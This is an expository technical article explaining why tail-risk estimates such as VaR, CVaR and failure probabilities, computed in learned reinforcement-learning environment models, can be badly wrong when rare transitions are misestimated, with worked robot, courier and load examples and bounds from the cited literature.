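# Why tail-risk estimates are sensitive to errors in learned environment models

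## What are tail-risk quantities, and how are they computed in a learned model?

Tail-risk quantities describe how large and how likely the worst losses are. Banks use them to decide how much capital they need to cover large losses, and engineers use them to keep the chance of a breakdown below a fixed limit. They are also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from the rewards or losses that follow its actions. The agent is usually trained to do well on average, but an agent with a good average can still fail disastrously in one run out of a hundred. Computing a tail-risk quantity requires the probabilities of what the environment will do next. These are unknown for most real environments, so people estimate them from recorded data and compute the risk in the resulting model. Errors in the model then cause errors in the risk estimate,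 and these are sometimes much larger.

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, losses that depend on states and actions, and a transition model that gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. A learned transition model is an estimate, made from data, of the environment's true one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The losses along a trajectory add up to a total loss L, which has a distribution because trajectories are random. Tail-risk quantities summarize that distribution.

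The example used throughout is a robot that makes 100 moves per trip. Each move has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall, which ends the trip with loss 1. A trip without a fall has loss 0. The robot completes all 100 moves with probability 0.9999^100, or about 0.99005, so the probability of a fall during a trip is about 0.00995. Since the loss is either 0 or 1, this is also the mean loss per trip.

### The quantile, the tail average and the failure limit

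The value-at-risk (VaR) at tail level alpha is the loss at the boundary of the worst fraction alpha of outcomes, for example the worst 1% when alpha is 0.01. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the 1 − alpha quantile of the cost. More exactly, it is the smallest number z such that the loss L is at most z with probability at least 1 − alpha. For the robot, the VaR at alpha 0.01 is 0, because slightly more than 99% of trips end without a fall. This value is correct but not very useful, because it doesn't show that falls happen at all. VaR can also jump when the distribution changes slightly. If the chance of a fall per move rose from 1 to 1.01 in 10,000, the robot would fall on 1.005% of its trips and the VaR at 0.01 would go from 0 to 1. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that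 quantiles in general are not continuous under small changes in the distribution.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), known in finance as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst alpha fraction of outcomes. It reflects how large the losses in the tail are as well as where the tail starts. At alpha = 1, CVaR equals the mean loss, and as alpha shrinks towards 0, it approaches the largest possible loss.

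The words "average over the worst fraction" need some care when many outcomes share the same loss. One tempting definition is the mean loss among all outcomes at least as bad as the VaR. For the robot at alpha 0.05 the VaR is 0, every trip is at least that bad, and the definition returns 0.00995, the plain average. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, show the same breakdown on another distribution and repair it by counting only as much of the boundary value as it takes to fill the tail. Their paper works with payoffs, where low is bad. Rewritten for losses, with v for the VaR, the corrected definition is

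CVaR = ( P(L > v) · E[L | L > v] + (alpha − P(L > v)) · v ) / alpha.

For the robot at alpha 0.05, the worst 5% of trips include all the falls, which make up 0.995% of trips. The rest of that 5% are safe trips with loss 0, so the average loss is 0.00995/0.05 = 0.199.

There is a second formula, which Chow and colleagues take as their definition and which is easier to compute with:

CVaR = the minimum over w of w + E[(L − w)+]/alpha.

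Here (L − w)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold w, or 0 if it does not. If the robot fails with probability p, the expression equals w + p(1 − w)/alpha for w between 0 and 1, which is a straight line in w. The minimum never lies outside that range. If p is below alpha, the line slopes upwards, so the minimum is p/alpha, at w = 0. If p is above alpha, the minimum is 1, at w = 1. The robot's CVaR is therefore min(1, p/alpha). With p = 0.00995, this gives 0.199 at alpha 0.05, 0.4975 at 0.02 and 0.995 at 0.01.

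The pattern also holds for losses other than 0 and 1. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a proposition about returns under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". In terms of losses, if the minimum loss is 0 and the probability of a larger loss is less than alpha, CVaR equals the mean loss divided by alpha.

Some designers ignore the size of losses and limit only the failure probability, the chance that a trajectory ever enters a state that the designer has marked as a failure. The usual constraint is that this probability must be at most delta. The robot barely meets the constraint for delta = 0.01 and violates it for delta = 0.005. When the loss is either 0 or 1, the constraint is nearly equivalent to a CVaR limit, since for delta below alpha, a failure probability of at most delta means a CVaR of at most delta/alpha.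 The two constraints differ when some failures are more severe than others, because a scratch and a wreck count equally toward the failure probability.

### Once per trip or once per move

A trip has 100 moves, so a risk measure can apply to the whole trip at once or to each move in turn. Static CVaR is the CVaR of the total loss of the trajectory, as above. Iterated CVaR works backwards from the last step and takes a CVaR at every one. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it for rewards; in losses the recursion is

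V_h(s) = c(s, a) + CVaR of V_{h+1}(s'),

where c is the immediate loss, s' is the random next state, and V is 0 after the final step. Du and colleagues recommend the iterated version where a catastrophe is unacceptable at any stage, with an unmanned helicopter flying near workers as one of their examples.

Static CVaR can rank risks inconsistently over time. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) describes a decision maker who will judge cost Y riskier than cost Z in every possible state tomorrow, yet judges Z riskier today. Composing one-step measures removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is harder to interpret. Static CVaR also makes it harder to find a good policy, because the best action can depend on the losses so far. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) uses a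 standard remedy: it adds to the state a running budget that starts at the threshold and shrinks along the way, so that ordinary step-by-step planning works again.

Chow and colleagues call iterated risk very conservative because the worst can happen at every step. It often is, but Iancu and colleagues argue that iterating a risk measure doesn't always give a higher figure than applying it once. In the robot example, it gives a lower one.

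| Tail level alpha | VaR | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.181 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.4975 | 0.394 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.634 |

At alpha 0.01, each step of the iterated calculation raises the probability of a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so over 100 moves iterated CVaR is 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634. Static CVaR averages over the worst 1% of trips, nearly all of which are falls, so it is close to 1. Iterated CVaR can be the larger of the two when a loss requires several pieces of bad luck in a row. For example, if there are just two moves, each with a 0.01 probability of a slip, and only two consecutive slips cause damage, static CVaR at 0.01 is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, while iterated CVaR is 1. Below, CVaR means static CVaR unless otherwise specified.

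### Probabilities that someone supplies, and probabilities that someone estimates

If the states are few enough to list and all the transition probabilities are given, a computer can calculate these quantities without simulation. This is done in probabilistic model checking, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe in *Probabilistic Model Checking* as the formal modelling and analysis of stochastic systems. One program for this, PRISM, can compute the probability that a failure shuts a system down within four hours, an example that *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives. Storm, another such program, handles both Markov chains and MDPs (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*).

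Let f(k) be the chance that the robot falls during its remaining k moves. Then f(0) = 0 and f(k) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 · f(k − 1), which gives f(100) ≈ 0.00995. CVaR is harder to compute when the policy has not yet been chosen, but Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time if each run's payoff is a single number that depends on the first target state it reaches. The robot's trip has that form, with the fall as a target. Both methods give answers that are exact, up to rounding, for the probabilities supplied.

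Listing every state becomes impossible as models grow. Statistical model checking instead samples random paths through the model and computes a confidence interval for the result. Budde and colleagues extended the statistical model checker MODES from averages to quantiles and CVaR, and tested it on a model with 17 billion states using only 100 and then 1,000 simulated paths. Their method places a band around the whole distribution of outcomes, with a half-width of √(ln(2/d)/(2k)) for k paths and an error chance of d. By that formula, estimating the robot's distribution to within 0.001 at 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million simulated trips. General bands like this one need many paths to capture rare events, but simulating more paths takes only computing time.

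None of this helps if the probabilities are wrong, and in a learned model they are estimates. The simplest estimate divides the number of times a given next state followed a state and action by the number of times the agent took that action in that state. Du and colleagues build their algorithm on such counts. The estimated probabilities still form an explicit table, which a model checker will process exactly as it would the true one.

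A table can't list every state when states are continuous or are camera images. A neural network can instead take the current state and action and output a distribution over next states. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded next states as likely as possible. Some engineers train an ensemble of separately fitted networks and use the disagreement between their predictions as a rough sign of where the data were thin. Video world models predict future camera frames from the current view and the planned actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys their growing use as simulators for training and evaluating robot policies. Video frames carry no label for "fallen", so a person or another program must decide which clips show a failure, and that judgement can be wrong as well.

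Networks of this kind serve as learned simulators. The user runs the model forward on its own predictions to collect many imagined trajectories (rollouts), then estimates the failure rate or the CVaR from them. The estimate contains both model error and sampling error, which comes from running finitely many rollouts. Running more rollouts reduces only the sampling error. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) prove a bound for known transitions and add a term proportional to 1/alpha when the agent must also learn the transitions.

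### The robot without its fall

Now suppose that the robot's engineers build the transition model by counting transitions in a log of ten trips. Nine in ten such logs contain no fall. With such a log, the estimated probability of a fall is 0, and every move in the model leads safely to the next position. The fall is outside the model's support, the set of transitions with probability above zero. The failure probability and mean loss computed in this model are therefore 0, and so is CVaR, iterated or static, at every tail level. A model checker would return the same values, and the robot would pass any limit on failure probability.

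The learned model is nevertheless very accurate by the usual measure, total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For one move of the robot, the true model assigns 0.9999 to safe passage and 0.0001 to a fall, while the learned model assigns 1 and 0, so the distance is 0.0001. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that, for simulated trajectories in general, the distance over a whole trajectory is at most the sum of the distances at each step. For a trip of 100 moves, it is therefore at most 0.01.

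Additive error is the difference between the estimated and the true probability, which is 0.0001 for both the fall and safe passage. Relative error is that difference divided by the true probability, which is 100% for the fall and 0.01% for safe passage. This error barely affects a prediction score averaged over moves, but it lowers the CVaR at alpha 0.01 from 0.995 to 0, on a scale from 0 to 1.

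This example is somewhat contrived, because all of the robot's loss depends on one rare kind of transition. A courier whose loss is lateness, the sum of a hundred ordinary delays, faces a different situation. The worst 1% of the courier's days consist mostly of the same red lights and slow lifts as every other day, and a month of records covers them well. Whether a risk estimate is fragile depends on which of these two cases it resembles. There is some reason to expect the robot's case where safety is at stake. Du and colleagues note that a state can be critical to risk even if the probability of visiting it is small, and Bourigault and colleagues similarly observe that runs of language-model agents seldom reach the states behind the worst outcomes. The claim to test is that tail quantities often depend on a small number of transitions, and that recorded data cover those transitions worst.

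## How far can a small model error move CVaR?

The missing fall changes the robot's CVaR so much because CVaR averages over a small fraction of outcomes. When alpha is 0.01, events that happen on 1% of trips can make up the whole tail, so a model that omits them can leave out everything that CVaR measures. In general, an error in the probabilities can move CVaR by up to 1/alpha times as much as it can move the mean.

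### Where the factor 1/alpha comes from

The factor follows from the earlier threshold formula,

CVaR = the minimum over w of w + E[(L − w)+]/alpha.

Suppose the total loss L always lies between 0 and M, and the true and the learned model give it different distributions. Let epsilon be the total variation distance between these distributions. For any threshold w between 0 and M, the excess (L − w)+ is also a number between 0 and M. Its expectations under the two models therefore differ by at most M · epsilon, which would require moving a probability of epsilon from an outcome with no excess to one with excess M. The formula divides the expectation by alpha, so the two versions of the whole expression differ by at most M · epsilon/alpha. This is true at every threshold. If two curves are never further apart than some distance, their lowest points differ in height by no more than that distance,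 so

|true CVaR − model's CVaR| ≤ M · epsilon/alpha.

At alpha = 1 this is the ordinary bound for the mean. At alpha = 0.01 it is 100 times larger.

A one-step example from Ni and Lai shows that the bound can be exact. In terms of losses, the example has the same form as the robot's trip, with a CVaR of p/alpha as long as p is at most alpha. If a model understates p by epsilon, its CVaR is too low by exactly epsilon/alpha. No bound with a factor smaller than 1/alpha can therefore hold without further assumptions.

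Many errors change CVaR much less. If the model shifts probability between two outcomes that both lie below the VaR, CVaR doesn't change. It also stops rising once the worst outcome fills the tail. Suppose a model doubles the robot's chance of a fall to 2 in 10,000 per move. At alpha 0.02, the CVaR rises from 0.4975 to 0.990. At alpha 0.005, it is 1 in both the true and the learned model, because more than 0.5% of trips end in a fall either way. The full factor applies when the misplaced probability moves between ordinary outcomes and the worst ones, and the worst ones don't already fill the tail.

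### When the error is as large as the tail

The bound above uses only the size of the error and the range of losses. A sharper one also uses the model's own estimate of the tail. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, derive it for robots that plan with a fast approximate model in place of a slow accurate one, but the theorem holds for any two loss distributions. Let epsilon now be a number such that, for every z, the true probability of a loss above z exceeds the model's by at most epsilon. (The total variation distance is always large enough.) If epsilon is below alpha, then

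true CVaR at alpha ≤ (epsilon/alpha) · M + (1 − epsilon/alpha) · (model's CVaR at alpha − epsilon).

The formula follows from the worst environment compatible with the model, which moves probability epsilon from the model's mildest outcomes to the maximum loss M. The worst fraction alpha of outcomes then has loss M with probability epsilon, and the remaining alpha − epsilon comes from the model's own worst outcomes. Their average is the right-hand side of the formula. Since such an environment is possible, the bound is the best one available from epsilon, M and the model's distribution.

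Pariente and Indelman also give a lower bound, which corresponds to the most favorable environment. There, the model's worst outcomes, up to a total probability of epsilon, never happen, and the true tail is the next worst fraction alpha.

The courier example shows how strongly the range of possible CVaR values depends on M. Suppose the courier's model treats every daily delay between 0 and 1 hour as equally likely, and epsilon is 0.01. The model's CVaR at alpha 0.05 is 0.975 hours. If no delay can exceed 1 hour, the true CVaR lies between 0.965 and 0.984 hours, so the model error hardly matters. Now suppose the van can break down and make the courier 10 hours late. The lower bound stays the same, but the upper bound rises to 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 0.98 = 2.784 hours, nearly three times the model's figure. The true CVaR reaches this upper bound if the van breaks down on one day in a hundred and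 the model treats those days as punctual.

For the robot model without falls, epsilon is 0.00995, the true probability of a fall during a trip. The model's CVaR is 0 at every level, and M is 1. At alpha 0.02, the upper bound is 0.00995/0.02 = 0.4975, which equals the true CVaR.

Once epsilon reaches alpha, the upper bound is M. Every outcome in the true tail could then be missing from the model, so the model's CVaR no longer limits the true CVaR from above. Choosing a smaller alpha to be more cautious therefore makes the estimate less trustworthy unless the model also improves. For the robot, the upper bound is M at any alpha of 0.00995 or below.

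Pariente and Indelman propose continuing past this point by replacing the theoretical maximum M with the largest loss among the simulated trajectories. They tested their bounds on three simulated tasks, each with a safe and a dangerous route, using an alpha of 0.5. In Laser Tag, where an agent must find and tag an opponent, the estimated epsilon was 0.52 to 0.53, and the bounds still separated the two routes. This substitution works if the approximate model also contains the danger. The robot model without falls does not, so its largest simulated loss is 0. At alpha 0.005 the supposed upper bound would be 0, while the true CVaR is 1. With 1,000 rollouts and an error chance of 5%, their stated guarantee for this version would give the bound at least a 93% probability of holding, yet here it fails every time. The largest simulated loss is a reasonable guess at an upper limit for one more trip,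 but CVaR depends on the few trips that exceed it, so M has to come from knowledge outside the model.

### Errors that add up over a trip

Engineers usually know something about the error of single transitions, not about the distribution of the total loss. Ni and Lai connect the two in what they call a CVaR simulation lemma. In terms of losses it reads

|true CVaR − model's CVaR| ≤ (M/alpha) · (sum over steps h of E[D_h]),

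where D_h is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next state at step h. The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits at that step. (M stands for the range of the total loss, if the smallest loss isn't 0.)

Their proof replaces one model with the other a step at a time. It starts with trajectories that follow one model throughout, then uses the other model for the first transition only, then for the first two, and so on. Each replacement changes a single transition, so it shifts the expected excess loss by at most M times the error of that transition, averaged over the states where the policy makes it. Adding up these bounds and dividing by alpha gives the lemma.

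The lemma can also be understood by running a real and an imagined trip side by side and keeping them identical for as long as possible. At each step, they diverge with probability equal to the total variation distance at that point. The lemma treats every divergence as a difference of M, as if one trip then went perfectly and the other as badly as possible.

The lemma holds whether the visits come from the true model or the learned one. In the robot model without falls, every trip lasts 100 moves, so the sum is 100 · 0.0001 = 0.01, and the bound at alpha 0.02 is 0.5. In the true environment, falls cut some trips short, so the sum is 0.00995 and the bound is 0.4975, which again equals the actual change. Longer trips give larger errors, as the following table shows for alpha 0.02 and the learned model's visits.

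| Moves per trip | Summed error | Bound on the change in CVaR | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4975 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 (the maximum possible) | 1 |

If every step of an H-step trip has the same error, the bound is informative only when that error is below alpha/H. For 1,000 steps and an alpha of 0.01, the error must be below 1 in 100,000.

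Pariente and Indelman prove that a similar sum bounds the difference between the loss distributions, but their per-step distance is twice the total variation distance. In the robot example, these distances add up to 0.02, so at alpha 0.02 their bound is already the maximum loss. The factor of two, which is harmless in most theory, matters here because without it the sum would be 0.01, only half of alpha.

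The sum of the errors is a worst case, and the real error can be far smaller. Suppose the learned model puts the chance of a fall at 0 for each of the first 50 moves and at 0.0002 for each of the last 50. Each move still has an error of 0.0001, so the bound at alpha 0.02 is still 0.5. But the errors almost cancel over the trip, and the CVaR changes by only about 0.00002. Errors can cancel like this only if some are too high and others too low, whereas a model learned from a log without falls has 100 errors in the same direction.

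Errors also don't have to accumulate at a constant rate. Pariente and Indelman give the example of an agent that can observe its surroundings only in lit areas. They approximate only the observation model, so no error accumulates while the agent crosses dark areas. Similarly, if a model is accurate along most of the route, the accumulated error depends on the few places where it isn't and how often the policy goes there.

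### Wrong losses and wrong probabilities

A model can also predict the trips correctly but assign them the wrong losses. The effect of this kind of error is easier to bound. If the model's loss for every trip is off by at most c, its CVaR is off by at most c at every tail level.

The reason lies in the properties of coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, list four of them. Three matter here: a loss that is higher in every case never has a lower risk, adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk, and the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. The first two properties give the bound of c. Together with the third, they also cover errors that affect only some trips. Suppose the true and the modelled loss differ by at most c, and only on a fraction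 epsilon of trips. The difference is then at most a robot-like gamble that costs c with probability epsilon, and the CVaR of that gamble is c · min(1, epsilon/alpha). Hence

|true CVaR − model's CVaR| ≤ c · min(1, epsilon/alpha).

The formula also covers wrong transitions. Epsilon is then the probability that the real and simulated trips diverge, and c is the most this can change the total loss. If the courier's model misjudges a few traffic lights, c is perhaps 10 minutes, so the CVaR is wrong by at most 10 minutes, even if the model is wrong every day and alpha is tiny. If the robot's model omits a fall, c is the entire range of losses.

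At alpha 0.02, if the robot's model includes the falls but gives them a loss of 0.9 instead of 1, the mean is wrong by 0.000995 and the CVaR by 0.04975. The CVaR error is 50 times larger, but it can't exceed 0.1 however small alpha becomes. If the model instead omits the falls, the CVaR is wrong by 0.4975, and this error grows to 1 as alpha shrinks.

The distinction also appears when an agent has to learn the rewards and the transitions together. Ni and Lai bound the regret of an agent that learns rewards from human comparisons, where regret is the total CVaR the agent gives up during training compared with the best policy. When the comparisons are uncorrupted, the leading term for learning the rewards grows with 1/√alpha, while the term for learning the transitions grows with 1/alpha. The reward term grows more slowly because the proof can use the average CVaR weight when only the rewards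 are uncertain. That average is one, even though a single bad trajectory can have a weight of up to 1/alpha.

The experiments ran for 6,000 episodes on a two-step problem. Learning the transitions as well added about 890 to 977 to a regret of about 2,600 to 2,700, which confirms that transition errors add regret of their own. Alpha was 0.2 throughout, so the experiments don't test how this added regret depends on alpha. Both terms are upper bounds, so they don't prove that transitions must be harder to learn.

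### What one more outcome does to CVaR and VaR

The bounds so far describe the worst case for an error of a given size. Statisticians also use a local measure, the influence function. They add a tiny amount of probability at one particular outcome, and record how much the estimate changes per unit of added probability. Cont and colleagues derive this function for expected shortfall. Rewritten for losses, with v for the VaR, the influence of an outcome with loss x is

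v + (x − v)+/alpha − CVaR.

The influence of a single loss on CVaR is the same for all losses below the VaR and rises with slope 1/alpha above it. For the mean, the slope is 1 everywhere. Cont and colleagues assume a distribution with a density, but the formula also works for the robot at alpha 0.02, where the VaR is 0 and the influence of a fall is 50 − 0.4975, or about 49.5. One extra fall in a log of 1,000 trips therefore raises the estimated CVaR by about 0.05 and the estimated mean by only 0.001.

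Cont and colleagues illustrate the effect with 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio. At a tail level of 1%, the VaR was $8.887 million and the expected shortfall was $9.291 million. By the formula above, adding one scenario with a $20 million loss would raise the expected shortfall by about $1.1 million, or 12%. In *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, Bartl and Eckstein (2024) also warn that changing one data point can significantly distort the usual estimate.

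Unlike CVaR, VaR rises by the same amount however far beyond it an added outcome lies. Cont and colleagues conclude that VaR estimated directly from past losses is more robust than expected shortfall. But the increase in VaR is (1 − alpha) divided by the density of losses at the VaR, so it is large when losses near the VaR are rare.

The robot is the extreme case because it has no losses between 0 and 1. When its probability per move rises from 0.000100 to 0.000101, its VaR at alpha 0.01 jumps to 1, but its CVaR rises only from 0.995 to 1. Over the whole trip, the two versions differ by a probability of about 0.0001. The error in VaR therefore has no general bound proportional to the model error.

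This is consistent with Cont and colleagues' result that the VaR estimate is robust wherever the quantile is unique, as it is at a fall chance of 0.000100. But robustness only means that sufficiently small errors have small effects, and here the errors must be smaller than about 5 in 10 million per move. Cont and colleagues' negative result for expected shortfall depends on losses that can be arbitrarily large. If losses can't exceed M, the 1/alpha bound rules out jumps in CVaR. So CVaR is the steadier measure for the robot, and VaR is steadier for a portfolio with no limit on its losses, provided the portfolio has enough losses near the VaR.

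As a compromise, Cont and colleagues suggest averaging the VaR over a range of tail levels that excludes the most extreme ones. The result is robust in their sense because it leaves out the falls, but that also makes it useless for the robot. The VaR is 0 at every tail level from 0.01 to 0.02, so its average over that range is also 0.

The sensitivity of a tail-risk estimate depends on how the analyst estimates the loss distribution. Suppose the analyst fits a normal distribution with mean zero to the data. At a tail level of 1%, VaR and CVaR are then about 2.33 and 2.67 times the fitted standard deviation. An outlier's influence on either estimate grows with the square of its size, so VaR loses the bounded influence it has when it is read directly from the observed losses. Ordinary outcomes also affect both estimates, because they help determine the standard deviation. Many learned simulators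 also predict distributions with a fixed shape, so their tail estimates may depend more on that assumed shape than on any extreme events in the data.

The comparison between VaR and expected shortfall changes again when someone optimizes the measure instead of just estimating it. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) examines this case for financial risk management. According to its abstract, in many simple problems, optimizing VaR generally gives solutions that are not robust, while optimizing expected shortfall generally gives robust ones.

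### A CVaR at every step

Iterated CVaR can be more sensitive than static CVaR because it can multiply a probability by up to 1/alpha at every step. Take the earlier example with two moves, where only two consecutive slips cause damage. If each slip has probability q, at most alpha, the static CVaR is q²/alpha and the iterated CVaR is (q/alpha)². Suppose alpha and the true q are both 0.01, but a model estimates q as 0.009. This error lowers the static CVaR from 0.01 to 0.0081 and the iterated CVaR from 1 to 0.81, a change 100 times as large. If damage required H slips in a row, the change in iterated CVaR would be 1/alpha^(H−1) times the change in static CVaR.

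The same power of alpha appears in the regret bound that Du and colleagues prove for an agent that learns under iterated CVaR. Apart from factors for the size of the problem and the number of episodes, the bound is

(1/alpha) · min( 1/√w, 1/√(alpha^(H−1)) ).

Here H is the number of steps, and w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at a given step. The factor 1/alpha in front comes from estimating a CVaR at a single step. The second factor reflects how much more weight iterated CVaR can give a state than its ordinary visit probability. The ratio of that weight to the visit probability is at most 1/alpha^(H−1), since each earlier step can contribute a factor of 1/alpha, and at most 1/w, since no weight can exceed one. With 100 steps and an alpha of 0.01, the term 1/√(alpha^(H−1)) is 10^99, so in practice the rarest reachable state determines the bound.

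Du and colleagues also show that this dependence is unavoidable in general. They construct a chain of states in which the agent advances to each next state only with a small probability, and the choice that matters comes in the last one. Any algorithm must reach that state often enough to learn which action is better there, and its regret grows with 1/√w. Their lower bound for such cases also has a factor of 1/√alpha, while the upper bound has 1/alpha, so the exact power of alpha is still unsettled.

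The robot doesn't have this problem, because a single fall causes the entire loss. If its model omits the falls, the iterated CVaR at alpha 0.02 drops from 0.394 to 0, a smaller change than the 0.4975 for static CVaR.

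## Why do failure probabilities change by large factors when a model is slightly wrong?

The 1/alpha bounds on CVaR limit only the additive error. For failure probabilities, this error is at most epsilon, the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions of trips. This bound is of little use when the permitted probability is tiny. Suppose a sturdier robot may fall on at most 1 trip in 10,000, and its model predicts 1 fall in 20,000 trips. With an epsilon of 0.001, the true probability could be 0.00105, more than ten times the limit. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020) consider the absolute error of limited interest for the same reason in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*.

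When the limit is small, the important measure of error is relative error, the factor by which the model is wrong. The robot's CVaR is wrong by the same factor as long as falls make up only part of the tail, so a model that understates the failure probability threefold also understates CVaR threefold.

### The sensitivity index

Most models have adjustable parameters, such as the chance of a fall per move. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2019), Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues measure how much a small change in a parameter θ changes the probability P(A) of a rare event A, relative to P(A) itself. Their sensitivity index is

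S(A) = d log P(A) / dθ.

If the index is 4, raising θ by 0.01 raises P(A) by about 4%.

The index has a second form, which explains where large values come from. Let p(x) be the probability (or density) of a single outcome x. The score W(x) = d log p(x)/dθ is the relative rate at which p(x) changes with θ. Since P(A) is the sum of p(x) over the outcomes in A, its derivative is the sum of p(x) · W(x) over the same outcomes. Dividing by P(A) gives

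S(A) = E[W | A],

the average score given that the rare event happens. Over all outcomes the score averages to zero, but over the outcomes in A it can be large.

The original robot's chance of a fall per move, θ, is 0.0001. A fall has a score of 1/0.0001 = 10,000, and a safe move has a score of about −1. Trips that end in a fall have an average of about 49 safe moves before it, so the index is about 10,000 − 49 = 9,951. If θ rises by 10%, or 0.00001, the probability of a fall during the trip rises by about 9.95%. The relative error is therefore almost the same for the whole trip as for a single move, but in other models a 10% error can become much larger.

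### A normal distribution that is slightly off

Suppose a part breaks when the load on it exceeds 3.719. The model predicts a normally distributed load with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives a failure probability of 0.0001. When θ is the mean, the score of a load x is x, so the sensitivity index is the average load among those that break the part, which is 3.96. If the true mean is 0.1, the true failure probability is 0.000148, about 1.5 times the model's estimate.

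An error in the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the failure probability is 0.00036, or 3.6 times the model's estimate. Shifting the mean adds 0.1 to every load, whereas increasing the standard deviation by 10% adds more to the large loads. For example, a load of 3.4 becomes 3.74, which breaks the part.

### Bounds for every event of a given probability

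Estimating the index directly requires simulated examples of the rare event, and a fresh set for each event. Statisticians have a standard bound that avoids this, the Cramér-Rao inequality. For a rare event it gives

|S(A)| ≤ √((1 − P(A))/P(A)) · √F,

where F = E[W²] is the Fisher information. The derivative of P(A) is the covariance between the score and an indicator that equals 1 when A happens. This covariance is at most the product of their standard deviations, √F and √(P(A)(1 − P(A))). Dividing by P(A) leaves a bound that grows like P(A) to the power −1/2. In the load example F is 1, so the bound is 100, about 25 times the actual index. Dupuis and colleagues call it "rather useless" for rare events.

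The bound is so loose because F is an average over all outcomes, so it allows for a score that is very large on exactly the outcomes in A. The robot comes close to that case because nearly all the variance of its score comes from falls, and the Cramér-Rao bound is almost exact for it. But the load's score rises gradually, which F alone doesn't capture.

The replacement uses more information about the score. Let H(a) = log E[exp(aW)] and M = −log P(A), so that M is larger for rarer events. Then

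S(A) ≤ the minimum over a > 0 of (H(a) + M)/a.

Dupuis and colleagues derive this bound from the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that uses powers of their likelihood ratio. A shorter proof uses the convexity of the exponential function, which implies that exp(a · S(A)) is at most the average of exp(aW) given A. That average is at most E[exp(aW)]/P(A), because the outcomes in A can't contribute more than the whole expectation. Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives the bound. Repeating the argument with −a gives a matching lower bound.

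For the mean of the load, H(a) = a²/2 and the minimum is √(2M). The paper prints √(2M + 1) for this example, but its general formula gives √(2M). The table below compares the two bounds with the actual index.

| Probability that the load exceeds the threshold | Actual index | Rényi-based bound | Cramér-Rao bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 4.29 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 5.26 | 1,000 |
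| 0.00000001 | 5.78 | 6.07 | 10,000 |

The new bound depends on the event only through its probability, so one calculation covers all equally rare events. It can still be hard to compute, since H(a) may depend on rare outcomes. If the score never exceeds a number b, Dupuis and colleagues show that bM + √(2FM) is a simpler upper bound. This simpler bound grows at most in proportion to log(1/P(A)).

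### Why the average prediction error is not enough

The index describes tiny changes in a parameter, but a learned model can be wrong by a finite amount and in ways that no single parameter describes. For this case, let P be the model's distribution, Q the true one, and R(x) the likelihood ratio, the true probability of x divided by the model's. Dupuis and colleagues prove that

log Q(A) − log P(A) ≤ the minimum over a > 1 of (log E[R^a] + M)/a,

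where the expectation is over the model's outcomes. When the true mean of the load is 0.1, this limits the increase in the failure probability to a factor of 1.53, compared with an actual factor of 1.48. When the true standard deviation is 1.1, the limit is 6.4 and the actual factor 3.6.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* why such a bound needs powers of the likelihood ratio R. For ordinary averages, controlling the mean of log R under the true distribution is enough. This mean is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the model's log-likelihood falls short of the true distribution's. Rare events require control of all the moments of log R.

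Training by maximum likelihood aims to make the KL divergence small, but a model with a small divergence can still get the failure probability wrong by a large factor. In the load example, the model with the wrong standard deviation has a KL divergence of 0.0097, and its failure probability is wrong by a factor of 3.6. A model whose mean is wrong by 0.139 has the same divergence, but its failure probability is wrong by a factor of only 1.7. In the robot example, if the model puts the chance of a fall at 1 in a billion per move when it is really 1 in 10,000, the divergence is only 0.00105 per move, about a ninth of the load model's. Yet the model understates the probability of a fall during the trip by a factor of nearly 100,000.

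If the model gives falls a probability of exactly 0, the divergence and the Rényi divergences in the bound are all infinite. Engineers wouldn't discover this error from a log without falls, because the model predicts every recorded move perfectly.

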